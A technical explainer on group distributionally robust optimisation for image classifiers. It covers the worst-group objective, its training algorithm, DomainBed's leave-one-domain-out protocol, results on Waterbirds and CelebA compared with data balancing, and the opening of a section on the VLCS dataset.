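# Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation and Its Failures on Multi-Domain Image Benchmarks

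## How group DRO works and how multi-domain benchmarks score it

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains machine learning models on data divided into groups. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, while group DRO minimises its error on whichever group it handles worst. A bird classifier, for example, can do well on nearly all photographs but badly on the few that show a seabird over land, and those few barely affect its average accuracy. On datasets like this, group DRO greatly raises accuracy on the worst group. Researchers have also tried it on the problem of classifying kinds of images that were absent from training, such as sketches when the model was trained on photographs and paintings. There it often does no better than ordinary training and sometimes does much worse, partly because of the method itself and partly because of how the image benchmarks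 score models.

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A model's parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, near zero for a good answer and larger for worse ones. ERM chooses the θ with the lowest average loss over the training data. Every example has equal weight, so if 95% of the examples come from one group, lowering that group's average loss by 0.01 outweighs raising the average loss of the rest by 0.18.

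A group is a labelled subset of the training data, defined by the practitioner. In the bird example, the natural choice is four groups, one for each pairing of bird type (waterbird or landbird) with background (water or land). In multi-domain image benchmarks, each training domain is a group, where a domain is a source of images with its own style or collection method. Training requires a group label for every example, but the model doesn't receive these labels at test time.

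### The objective

Write L_g(θ) for the average loss of model θ on group g, and suppose there are m groups. The group weights q₁, …, q_m are non-negative numbers that sum to one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the group DRO objective as

min over θ of max over q of [ q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ) ].

Group DRO can be read as a game in which an opponent looks at the finished model and then chooses the proportion of each group in the test data. The goal is to find the model that performs best under the worst choice of proportions.

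The mixture with the highest loss always puts all its weight on the worst group. Suppose that group has loss M. Every L_g is at most M, so the weighted sum is at most (q₁ + … + q_m) × M, which equals M because the weights sum to one. Giving the worst group a weight of one reaches M exactly. With three groups at losses 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, equal weights give 0.73, and no mixture gives more than 1.5. The objective is therefore to minimise the largest L_g, and a bound on the m group losses also bounds the loss on each of the infinitely many mixtures.

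The idea predates Sagawa and colleagues' version. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a maximin form of regression for grouped data in 2015. Hu and colleagues (2018) used a worst-group objective for changes in how common each label is, and Oren and colleagues (2019) used one in language modelling for changes in where the text comes from. Sagawa and colleagues added a study of large neural network classifiers and a training algorithm with a convergence proof. The definition has stayed the same since. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026), which deals with medical prediction, starts from the same maximum over mixtures and the same reduction to the worst group.

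Distributionally robust optimisation can also use other sets of test distributions, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues avoid these sets because they can lead to overly pessimistic models, which guard against data that would never occur in practice. Defining the set by groups keeps it small and realistic, provided the groups capture the changes that will happen. This condition matters a good deal on the image benchmarks.

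Group DRO computes each L_g on the training data, and a large network can push all of these losses to nearly zero. The average and the maximum are then nearly equal, which leaves almost no gap between groups for the method to reduce, so group DRO needs regularisation to work at all.

### The algorithm

Finding the worst group, training on it alone for a while and then looking again would be a crude way to minimise a maximum, since the model would lurch from group to group. Oren and colleagues' algorithm picked the worst group afresh at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a running set of group weights and moves them gradually. In the form that image benchmarks use, with a small batch of examples from every group at each step, it goes like this:

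1. Start with equal weights on all groups.
2. Compute the model's current loss on each group's batch.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size for the weights.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Take one gradient step on θ to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, using the new weights. Then return to step 2.

The version in the convergence proof follows the same logic, but it draws one example at a time, from a group chosen uniformly at random, and updates only that group's weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO's running time was within 5% of ordinary stochastic gradient descent's, because computing the losses and gradients takes up nearly all the time in both.

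Take three groups with equal weights, losses 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, and η = 0.1. The multipliers are exp(0.02) = 1.020, exp(0.05) = 1.051 and exp(0.15) = 1.162. Multiplying and renormalising gives weights of about 0.316, 0.325 and 0.359. That is a gentle nudge. But the multiplications accumulate, and if the losses stayed where they are, the weights would go as follows:

| Steps | Group 1 (loss 0.2) | Group 2 (loss 0.5) | Group 3 (loss 1.5) |
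|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 0.166 | 0.224 | 0.610 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| 100 | 0.000002 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

After 100 steps the third group holds over 99.99% of the weight, so the model is effectively training on that group alone. In a real run the losses change, since step 5 puts the most emphasis on the group with the largest weight. But the ratio between two groups' weights equals exp(η × the sum of all past differences in their losses), so for the second group to regain equal weight after those 100 steps, its loss would have to exceed the third group's by 1.0 for another 100 steps. A group that stays hard for a long time, for whatever reason, therefore continues to dominate training afterwards.

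How well does this work? Let T be the number of steps, and let the error be the gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged model (the average of θ over all T steps) and the lowest worst-group loss that any θ can reach. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most

2m × √( 10 × (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T ).

Here B_Θ bounds the size of θ, B_∇ bounds how steeply the loss can change with θ, and B_ℓ bounds the loss itself. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, a standard rate, and grows with the number of groups. If all three constants are 1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 76,000 steps with three groups and about 402,000 with six. Later algorithms have cut the number of samples needed by roughly a factor of m.

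The proof covers only losses that are convex in θ, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck. The loss of a deep neural network is not convex, so the bound is not a guarantee for the image benchmarks. The case for using the algorithm there rests on its stable training in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The bound also applies only to the worst-group loss among the m groups, not to any other data.

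### What the worst case costs

A model with a single parameter t shows the trade that group DRO makes. Let there be two training domains, with losses

L₁(t) = t² and L₂(t) = (t − 1)² + 0.5.

The first domain's loss, L₁, is lowest at t = 0, and the second's, L₂, is lowest at t = 1. The second domain is harder, since no value of t brings L₂ below 0.5. ERM with equal amounts of data from both domains minimises the average loss, which gives t = 0.5. There L₁ is 0.25 and L₂ is 0.75, so the average is 0.5 and the worst is 0.75. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two losses. At t = 0.5 the larger is L₂, so group DRO raises t until the two losses are equal. This happens at t = 0.75, where both are 0.5625.

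Group DRO has lowered the worst loss by 0.1875 and raised the average by 0.0625. If the test data are a mixture of these two domains, its loss is 0.5625 whatever the proportions, while ERM's ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Group DRO has the lower loss only when the second domain makes up more than 62.5% of the mixture. So even in the setting it was designed for, group DRO is a safeguard against an unfavourable shift in the proportions, and someone who expects them to stay as they were will usually do better without it.

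A third domain, unseen in training, might have loss (t − 0.2)². Its loss would be 0.09 under ERM's solution and 0.3025 under group DRO's. If its optimum were at 1 instead, its loss would be 0.25 under ERM and 0.0625 under group DRO. For losses of this shape, group DRO does better when the unseen domain's optimum is above 0.625, halfway between the two solutions, and ERM does better when it is below. The training data don't show where a new domain's optimum will fall. The ceiling of 0.5625 also doesn't apply to unseen domains. One with its optimum at −1 would have a loss of 2.25 under ERM and 3.0625 under group DRO.

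The constant 0.5 in L₂ represents difficulty that no model can remove, such as wrong labels or blurred images, and is largely why group DRO moves t towards the second domain. Konti and colleagues object to the worst-group objective because a high loss may only mean that a group's data carry little information. They therefore subtract from each group's loss an estimate of the lowest loss that any model in the class could reach on that group. The difference is called regret, or excess loss. In the example, the lowest reachable losses are 0 and 0.5, so the regrets at t = 0.5 are both 0.25, and minimising the larger regret gives the same answer as ERM.

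The example also shows that group DRO can end with weight on more than one group. For a fixed model with unequal losses, the weights that maximise the loss are all on the group with the higher loss. At t = 0.75, however, the two losses are equal, so every weighting gives the same loss. The weights that keep the model there are one quarter on the first domain and three quarters on the second, since minimising 0.25 × L₁ + 0.75 × L₂ gives t = 0.75. In this case group DRO is equivalent to ERM with those weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist whenever the losses are convex, under some technical conditions. They also give a non-convex counterexample with only two data points, in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even when the right weights exist, finding them is no easier than solving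 the group DRO problem.

### Two kinds of shift and four accuracies

People often use "robustness" to cover two situations, which the example represents with its mixture of training domains and its unseen domain. The first is subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of groups that were all present in training, such as an increase in seabirds over land. The second is domain shift, a move to a domain absent from training. The group DRO objective directly addresses subpopulation shift. It may also help with domain shift, if a model has to rely on features that carry over to new domains in order to avoid doing badly on any training domain. This is a reasonable hope in some cases, but the U-shaped curves above show how it can fail in others, because the new domain may lie outside every mixture of the training domains.

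Each situation has its own measure of success, and each measure comes in an average and a worst-case form. That makes four quantities:

| | Groups or domains seen in training | Domains left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Close to what ERM optimises | The headline figure of multi-domain image benchmarks |
| Worst accuracy | Close to what group DRO optimises | Readable from per-domain results, where a benchmark prints them |

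The qualifier "close to" is needed because training works on losses, and a model's loss can change without any prediction changing from wrong to right. Below, worst-group accuracy always means the lower left cell, measured on new test data from groups that were all seen in training. Held-out accuracy means accuracy on a domain that was left out of training. Group DRO's successes are in the lower left cell and its failures are mostly in the upper right, so the successes and failures differ both in which test data are used and in how the results are combined.

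Average accuracy and worst-domain accuracy can move independently, so an average can hide how methods differ on their worst domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested ERM and group DRO on Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations, leaving out each location in turn. ERM's average held-out accuracy was 47.2% and group DRO's was 47.0%, but ERM's accuracy at its worst location was 37.6%, compared with 40.1% for group DRO. These differences are within a few standard errors, and in the rerun that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021 the averages were 46.1% for ERM and 43.2% for group DRO, so the case for either method on this dataset is weak.

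### The DomainBed protocol

Those results come from DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their paper. It has since become the usual way to compare methods on multi-domain images. Earlier papers differed in network, data handling and tuning, and some did not state how their settings were chosen, so the test data may have been used. DomainBed runs every method through the same procedure on seven datasets.

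| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | 4 photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| Office-Home | art, clipart, product images, real photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera locations | 24,788 | 10 |
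| DomainNet | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

The procedure is leave-one-domain-out evaluation. On a dataset with domains A, B, C and D, one model is trained on A, B and C and tested on D, another is trained on A, B and D and tested on C, and so on. The reported figure is the average of the four held-out accuracies, each from a different model. Because each model is tested on only one held-out domain, the lowest of the four accuracies is not the worst case of any one model.

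For each held-out domain, DomainBed draws 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are fixed before training. They include the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, plus any specific to the method, which for group DRO is the step size η. DomainBed uses a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, for all images except the MNIST digits. It runs the whole study three times, making every random choice anew each time. VLCS has four domains, so each method requires 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 trained networks, plus any extra ones needed for model selection.

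The figures in DomainBed's tables are means over the three repeats, each with a standard error. With only three repeats, a strict 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side of the mean, so a printed "± 0.6" corresponds to an interval of about ± 2.6 points. Most of the differences between methods on these benchmarks are smaller than that.

Someone has to pick one of the 20 trained models, and the held-out domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat this choice as part of the method and report results under three model selection rules. All three rely on splitting every domain into a large part (80%) for training and final scoring and a small part (20%) for choosing hyperparameters. The conference version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) illustrates this split on four domains like those above.

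Training-domain validation pools the small parts of A, B and C and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This makes sense if D resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation simulates testing on an unseen domain using only the training data. For each hyperparameter setting, it trains three more models, one without A, one without B and one without C, scores each on the domain left out, and keeps the setting with the best average. The model tested on D is the one trained on all three domains with that setting. This makes sense if domains are something like random draws from a larger population, though an estimate from three draws is bound to be rough. Test-domain validation, or the oracle rule, selects a model using the small part of D itself. To limit this access to the test domain, it considers only the final checkpoint of each of the 20 runs. Gulrajani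 and Lopez-Paz do not regard it as a valid way to benchmark, but it shows how much better the choice could have been.

The model-selection rule can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. With camera location L100 of Terra Incognita left out, group DRO in the 2020 results scored 31.8% under cross-validation, 47.2% under training-domain validation and 61.2% under the oracle rule. ERM scored 47.5%, 50.8% and 59.9%. Group DRO was therefore 15.7 points behind ERM under cross-validation but 1.3 points ahead under the oracle rule.

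None of these rules ranks models by accuracy on the worst training domain. Sagawa and colleagues chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so both training and selection targeted worst-group performance. DomainBed trains group DRO for worst-case performance but selects models by average performance. It is hard to say in general whether this mismatch helps or hurts group DRO. Selection may discard the settings where group DRO differs most from ERM, which could even improve its results on an average-based score.

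Yu (2024) points out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that, under DomainBed's protocol, information from the test domain can still leak into the results through the hyperparameter search space. Yu recommends evaluating on several test domains.

The DomainBed paper gives two different ranges for its random search over group DRO's η, which has a default of 0.01. The hyperparameter table gives 0.1 to 10, while the code printed in the same paper gives 0.001 to 0.1. These ranges produce very different algorithms. With η = 10 and the losses of the worked update above, a single step moves the weights as far as 100 steps do at η = 0.1, almost all the way onto one domain. With η = 0.001, it takes 100 steps to get from equal weights to 0.316, 0.325 and 0.359. The table has the same range for two other methods in the neighbouring rows, so a copying error in the table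 seems more likely than an error in the code. The conference version repeats the discrepancy, and it is unclear from the printed text which range produced the published numbers.

### How DomainBed samples its domains

When groups differ greatly in size, much of group DRO's advantage over ERM can come from giving the small groups more weight. In the two-domain example, if 90% of the images come from the first domain, ERM on the pooled data gives t = 0.1 and losses of 0.01 and 1.31. Drawing the same number of images from each domain raises t to 0.5 and lowers the worst loss to 0.75. Group DRO lowers it further, to 0.5625. Equal sampling alone therefore achieves about three quarters of the total improvement in the worst loss.

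DomainBed appears to give ERM that part for free. Its appendix describes the interface that every method has to follow, and the update function receives a list of minibatches, one for each training domain. The search space contains a single batch size with no separate value for each domain. An ERM that averages the loss over what it receives will therefore count each domain equally, however many images the domain has. The appendix prints the update code for group DRO and leaves out the one for ERM, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one. (The group DRO code also divides its weighted loss by the number of domains, a constant factor that Adam, the optimiser DomainBed uses, mostly cancels.)

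The baseline in DomainBed is thus a domain-balanced ERM, and group DRO with η close to zero would be nearly the same algorithm. DomainBed compares equal weights with weights that depend on the losses. WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, supports both standard and group-based sampling. Its *Get started* guide describes a standard data loader and a group loader that by default picks groups uniformly at random, which gives small groups extra weight. A gap between group DRO and ERM can therefore include the effect of balancing in one benchmark but not in another.

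## Waterbirds and CelebA: where group DRO works and what it needs

Group DRO's best-known successes with images come from two datasets in which every test group also appears in training. Waterbirds is the full version of the bird example. Sagawa and colleagues built it by pasting birds cut from one dataset's photographs onto backgrounds from another, with oceans and lakes for water and two kinds of forest for land. In the training set, 95% of each bird type appears on the matching background. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. The misleading cue is the person's sex, since 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men. Each dataset has two classes and two values of the cue, which makes four groups.

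| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly but misclassify all 56 waterbirds on land. To measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably, Sagawa and colleagues put each bird type on both backgrounds equally often in the validation and test sets. They compute average accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by their training proportions, so the averages below describe data with the same mix as the training set.

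### Training to zero loss

Sagawa and colleagues first used standard training settings for both methods. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, with the usual weak L2 penalty. An L2 penalty discourages large parameters by adding λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, and the usual λ is 0.0001. The models from both methods classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly. On CelebA's test set, however, both methods had the same worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

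Both models had almost no loss left in any group, so they were already close to optimal for both objectives. The group weights multiply the gradients of the group losses, which are tiny when the losses are near zero, so even a large weight has little effect. The weights also change very slowly. If two groups have losses of 0.001 and 0.003 and η is 0.1, the ratio between their weights takes about 3,500 steps to double.

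A large network can memorise the 1,387 blond men in the training set and still rely on the person's sex to classify everyone else. It then has perfect training accuracy on blond men without having learned to recognise new ones. Group DRO acts on training losses, which don't show this generalisation gap.

At this stage, group DRO and ERM perform similarly on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 76.9% and ERM's was 60.0%. Two networks can both fit every training image and still differ on new ones. The group weights affect early training, when losses are still large, and this may explain the difference, though the experiments don't test it.

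### Regularisation leaves a trade to make

Next, Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. In one experiment they raised the penalty λ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In another they kept the weak penalty and stopped training after one epoch. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training and test sets.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
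|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

A strong penalty prevents the network from memorising every exception, so some training loss remains. Under ERM this loss falls on the rare groups, where it raises the average loss least, while group DRO shifts it to the common groups. The penalty also makes training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy, so group DRO's improvements on rare groups in training largely carry over to new images.

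Regularisation alone does not fix poor worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. The 63-point gap between group DRO and ERM under that penalty is therefore partly because ERM got worse. Group DRO's gain over ERM with the standard penalty is still large, at about 25 points.

### Adjusting for group size

Even under the strong penalty, groups differ in how well they generalise. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues' remedy is to add an allowance to each group's training loss, so that the objective becomes

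min over θ of max over g of [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ],

where n_g is the number of training images in group g and C is a hyperparameter. The form follows the usual pattern of statistical bounds, in which the generalisation gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The allowance doesn't depend on θ, so adding it to an average loss would change nothing. Inside a maximum it changes which group counts as the worst.

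On Waterbirds the best value was C = 2. The allowance is then 2/√56 = 0.267 for waterbirds on land and 2/√3,498 = 0.034 for landbirds on land, so the two groups tie when the smaller one's training loss is 0.233 lower. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The average fell because landbirds on land make up 73% of it. Each point of accuracy lost in that group lowers the average by 0.73 points, while a gain of 5.9 points on the smallest group would raise it by only 0.07. At C = 4 the correction was too strong, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

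On CelebA the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy barely changed. The smallest group in CelebA has 25 times as many images as the smallest group in Waterbirds, so for the same C the difference between the largest and smallest groups' allowances is only a fifth as large. Sagawa and colleagues also found that the L2 penalty had already made the generalisation gaps on CelebA fairly even across groups.

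### What the gain costs

In their final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty, the stopping time and C by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Compared with ERM, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 points on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. If the test data have the same group proportions as the training data, group DRO's error rate on Waterbirds is 6.5%, more than twice ERM's 3.0%.

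A second drawback is a possible loss of precision, which none of these accuracies measure. Worst-group accuracy on blond men is the share of blond men that the model recognises as blond, while precision is the share of its "blond" predictions that are correct. When one class is rare, one can rise while the other falls. In CelebA's training data, non-blond men outnumber blond men 48 to 1. Suppose a model recognises 48% of the blond men and wrongly calls 0.5% of the other men blond. About two thirds of its "blond" predictions for men are then correct. If a second model recognises 89% of the blond men but wrongly calls 7% of the others blond, only about a fifth are correct. These error rates for non-blond men are invented, but with such an imbalance even a small rise in them can make wrong "blond" predictions outnumber correct ones.

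Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found this conflict in practice. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. On the datasets for which they plotted the relationship, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. They note that this matters in medical diagnosis, where low precision means many false alarms. The pattern is a correlation across methods and isn't specific to group DRO, but anyone who chooses a model by worst-group accuracy alone risks choosing one with low worst-case precision.

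### Worst-group training or balanced data

Sagawa and colleagues also trained a reweighted version of ERM that draws from each group with equal probability, to see how much the worst-group objective adds to balancing the groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% with balancing and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Balancing alone achieved 88% of group DRO's gain over ERM on Waterbirds and 86% on CelebA.

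The remaining differences of 3.4 and 5.6 points are somewhat uncertain. Sagawa and colleagues' standard errors imply that CelebA's worst group has about 180 test images, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by more than half a point. Group DRO could also use the size adjustment, which has no equivalent in the balanced method. Without this adjustment, group DRO with the strong penalty reached 84.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.0% for the balanced method, although the balanced method's settings came from a wider search.

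In theory the two approaches can differ more. Even for convex losses, the fixed weights that reproduce the group DRO solution need not be the balanced ones, and for non-convex losses there may be no such weights. A simplified version of Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample, with three candidate models and two data points, shows why. The first model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, the second has 1 and 0, and the third has 0.6 on both. Group DRO can choose the third model because it has the lowest worst-case loss. No fixed weights favour it, because its weighted average loss is always 0.6, while either the first or the second model has one of at most 0.5.

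Later experiments suggest that this advantage matters little on the two image datasets. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) compared group DRO with the reweighted sampling just described and with subsampling, which discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and ran each setting five times. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison within a benchmark of more than 5,000 models. The table compares both studies' worst-group accuracies with the earlier ones.

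| Study and balancing method | Waterbirds: ERM | Balanced | Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | Balanced | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, reweighting | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting | 85.5% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 79.7% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues, subsampling | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
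| Joshi and colleagues, group balancing | 80.1% | 88.1% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 88.6% | 89.4% |

Balancing scores higher than group DRO on Waterbirds in both later studies, and group DRO scores slightly higher on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three methods on either dataset. Joshi and colleagues write that balancing wins on all their datasets, but their figures show group DRO ahead by 0.8 points on CelebA. On their three other datasets, which have eight or sixteen groups, balancing led by 2.8 to 4.4 points. They suspect that constantly changing weights make optimisation harder when there are many groups. On the sixteen-group dataset, group DRO ended with very different weights on rare groups of the same size and class, which may have led it to overfit some of them.

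The ERM columns changed even more than the others. Group DRO led ERM by 27.7 points on Waterbirds and 41.1 on CelebA in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, but by 1.6 and 7.2 in Idrissi and colleagues'. Idrissi and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but they tuned more settings. For example, their best ERM model on Waterbirds used batches of 4 images, while Sagawa and colleagues always used 128. Much of group DRO's early lead therefore seems to have come from an ERM baseline that needed more tuning.

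Reweighting needs regularisation too. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy over their four datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets) fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12.0 for reweighting, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. The behaviour of linear classifiers may explain the difference. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, unregularised training by gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest to it. Reweighting the examples does not move this boundary, but removing some of them can, so subsampling can help even when the model fits all the remaining data. Subsampling is also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

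Group DRO has a clear advantage on one dataset, MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The misleading cue is a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions. Group DRO reached 78.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 69.6% for reweighting and 68.9% for subsampling, and Sagawa and colleagues had found a similar lead. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild problem because it loses the use of much of the data, while group DRO can shift its weights by only as much as the losses require.

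### Group labels and model selection

All these results depend on group labels, but the labels need not be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment, replacing the label for sex with one for whether the person wears lipstick and adding four irrelevant labels, including eyeglasses and smiling. With hair colour, these labels define 64 groups. Group DRO's worst accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, lower than the 86.7% it reached when trained on those four groups but far above ERM's 37.8%.

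Much less of the benefit remains when there are no labels for the cue at all. Yang and colleagues tested this case, in which group DRO can only use the classes as groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.1% on Waterbirds and 68.3% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.6% for ERM. Reweighting the classes gave 71.9% and 69.6%. Treating all waterbirds as one group does little for the 56 on land, because they are only 5% of that group.

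Group labels are especially valuable for choosing a model. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO lost 14.9 points of worst-group accuracy, averaged over their four datasets. Reweighting lost 17.2 and subsampling 10.4. These losses are larger than most differences between the methods, and DomainBed also selects by average accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that selecting by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, can serve as a substitute. On six datasets, this came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice on average, while selecting by overall accuracy fell short by 15.0.

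### Very small groups

The smallest training group in Waterbirds has only 56 images, but the validation set contains more of the rare combinations than a random sample would. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested that situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They cut several datasets to 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and made the misleading cue so strong that each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. One version of each dataset had two rare groups and the other had one.

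They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM, then continued training it with group DRO and a strong penalty. Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.4% on the version of the CelebA hair-colour task with two rare groups, and from 40.6% to 43.0% on the version with one. The smallest test group has 165 images, so if it was also the worst group, the gains amount to two and four more images classified correctly.

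The zero-loss problem may again be part of the explanation. Delzer and Bender suggest that group DRO had little loss to reweight at first, because the starting networks already classified every training image in these two versions correctly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the starting networks also fitted every training image on a synthetic task, where the network has to judge the brightness of a small square and ignore that of the background. Group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy on that task from 1.8% to 50.3% in one version and from 12.0% to 58.8% in the other. Delzer and Bender's other reason is that eight faces can't cover the variety of hair, lighting and pose in a group of people. This may matter less for the coloured squares, which eight images may represent tolerably well. But the faces did contain more information than group DRO extracted, since a method that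 penalises the network's sensitivity to the misleading cue reached 55.8% and 66.1% on the two hair-colour versions with the same group labels.

A separate difficulty is that a group with two validation images can only have a validation accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that correctly classifies 40% of the group overall has a 16% chance of getting both validation images right, and among ten independent models of that quality, the chance that at least one does so is over 80%. A model that correctly classifies 80% has a 36% chance of missing at least one. Delzer and Bender selected models by the average of the four group accuracies, so one image from a two-image group could shift the score by 12.5 points.

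Delzer and Bender's results on a smile-detection task show how erratic this can be. The misleading cue was the opacity of a watermark, and in the version with two rare groups, the starting network had a worst-group accuracy of 7.3%. Group DRO lowered this to 4.8% with the true group labels but raised it to 40.8% with labels inferred by clustering, even though the inferred labels were wrong for most of the images assigned to one of the rare groups. Worse labels are unlikely to have improved the method itself. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable model selection, and conclude that with so few rare images in the validation set, there is no reliable way to tell which trained model is robust.

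## VLCS: a small fall in average accuracy and its possible causes

Unlike Waterbirds and CelebA, VLCS tests models on a domain left out of training. It combines photographs from four older collections, VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09, whose initials form its name. The domains differ in how people collected and labelled the photographs, whereas those of PACS differ in artistic style. In the figures that later papers copy, average held-out accuracy on VLCS is 77.5% for ERM and 76.7% for group DRO, a gap small enough to be chance. In the same figures, group DRO does no better than ERM on the hardest collection, although one might expect a method built around the worst case to do so.

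### Four collections, five classes

The task is to decide whether a photograph shows a bird, a car, a chair, a dog or a person. VLCS has 10,729 images, and the mix of classes varies a great deal between domains.

| Domain | Bird | Car | Chair | Dog | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 237 | 123 | 118 | 67 | 870 | 1,415 |
| LabelMe | 80 | 1,209 | 89 | 43 | 1,235 | 2,656 |
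| SUN09 | 21 | 933 | 1,036 | 31 | 1,261 | 3,282 |
| VOC2007 | 330 | 699 | 428 | 420 | 1,499 | 3,376 |

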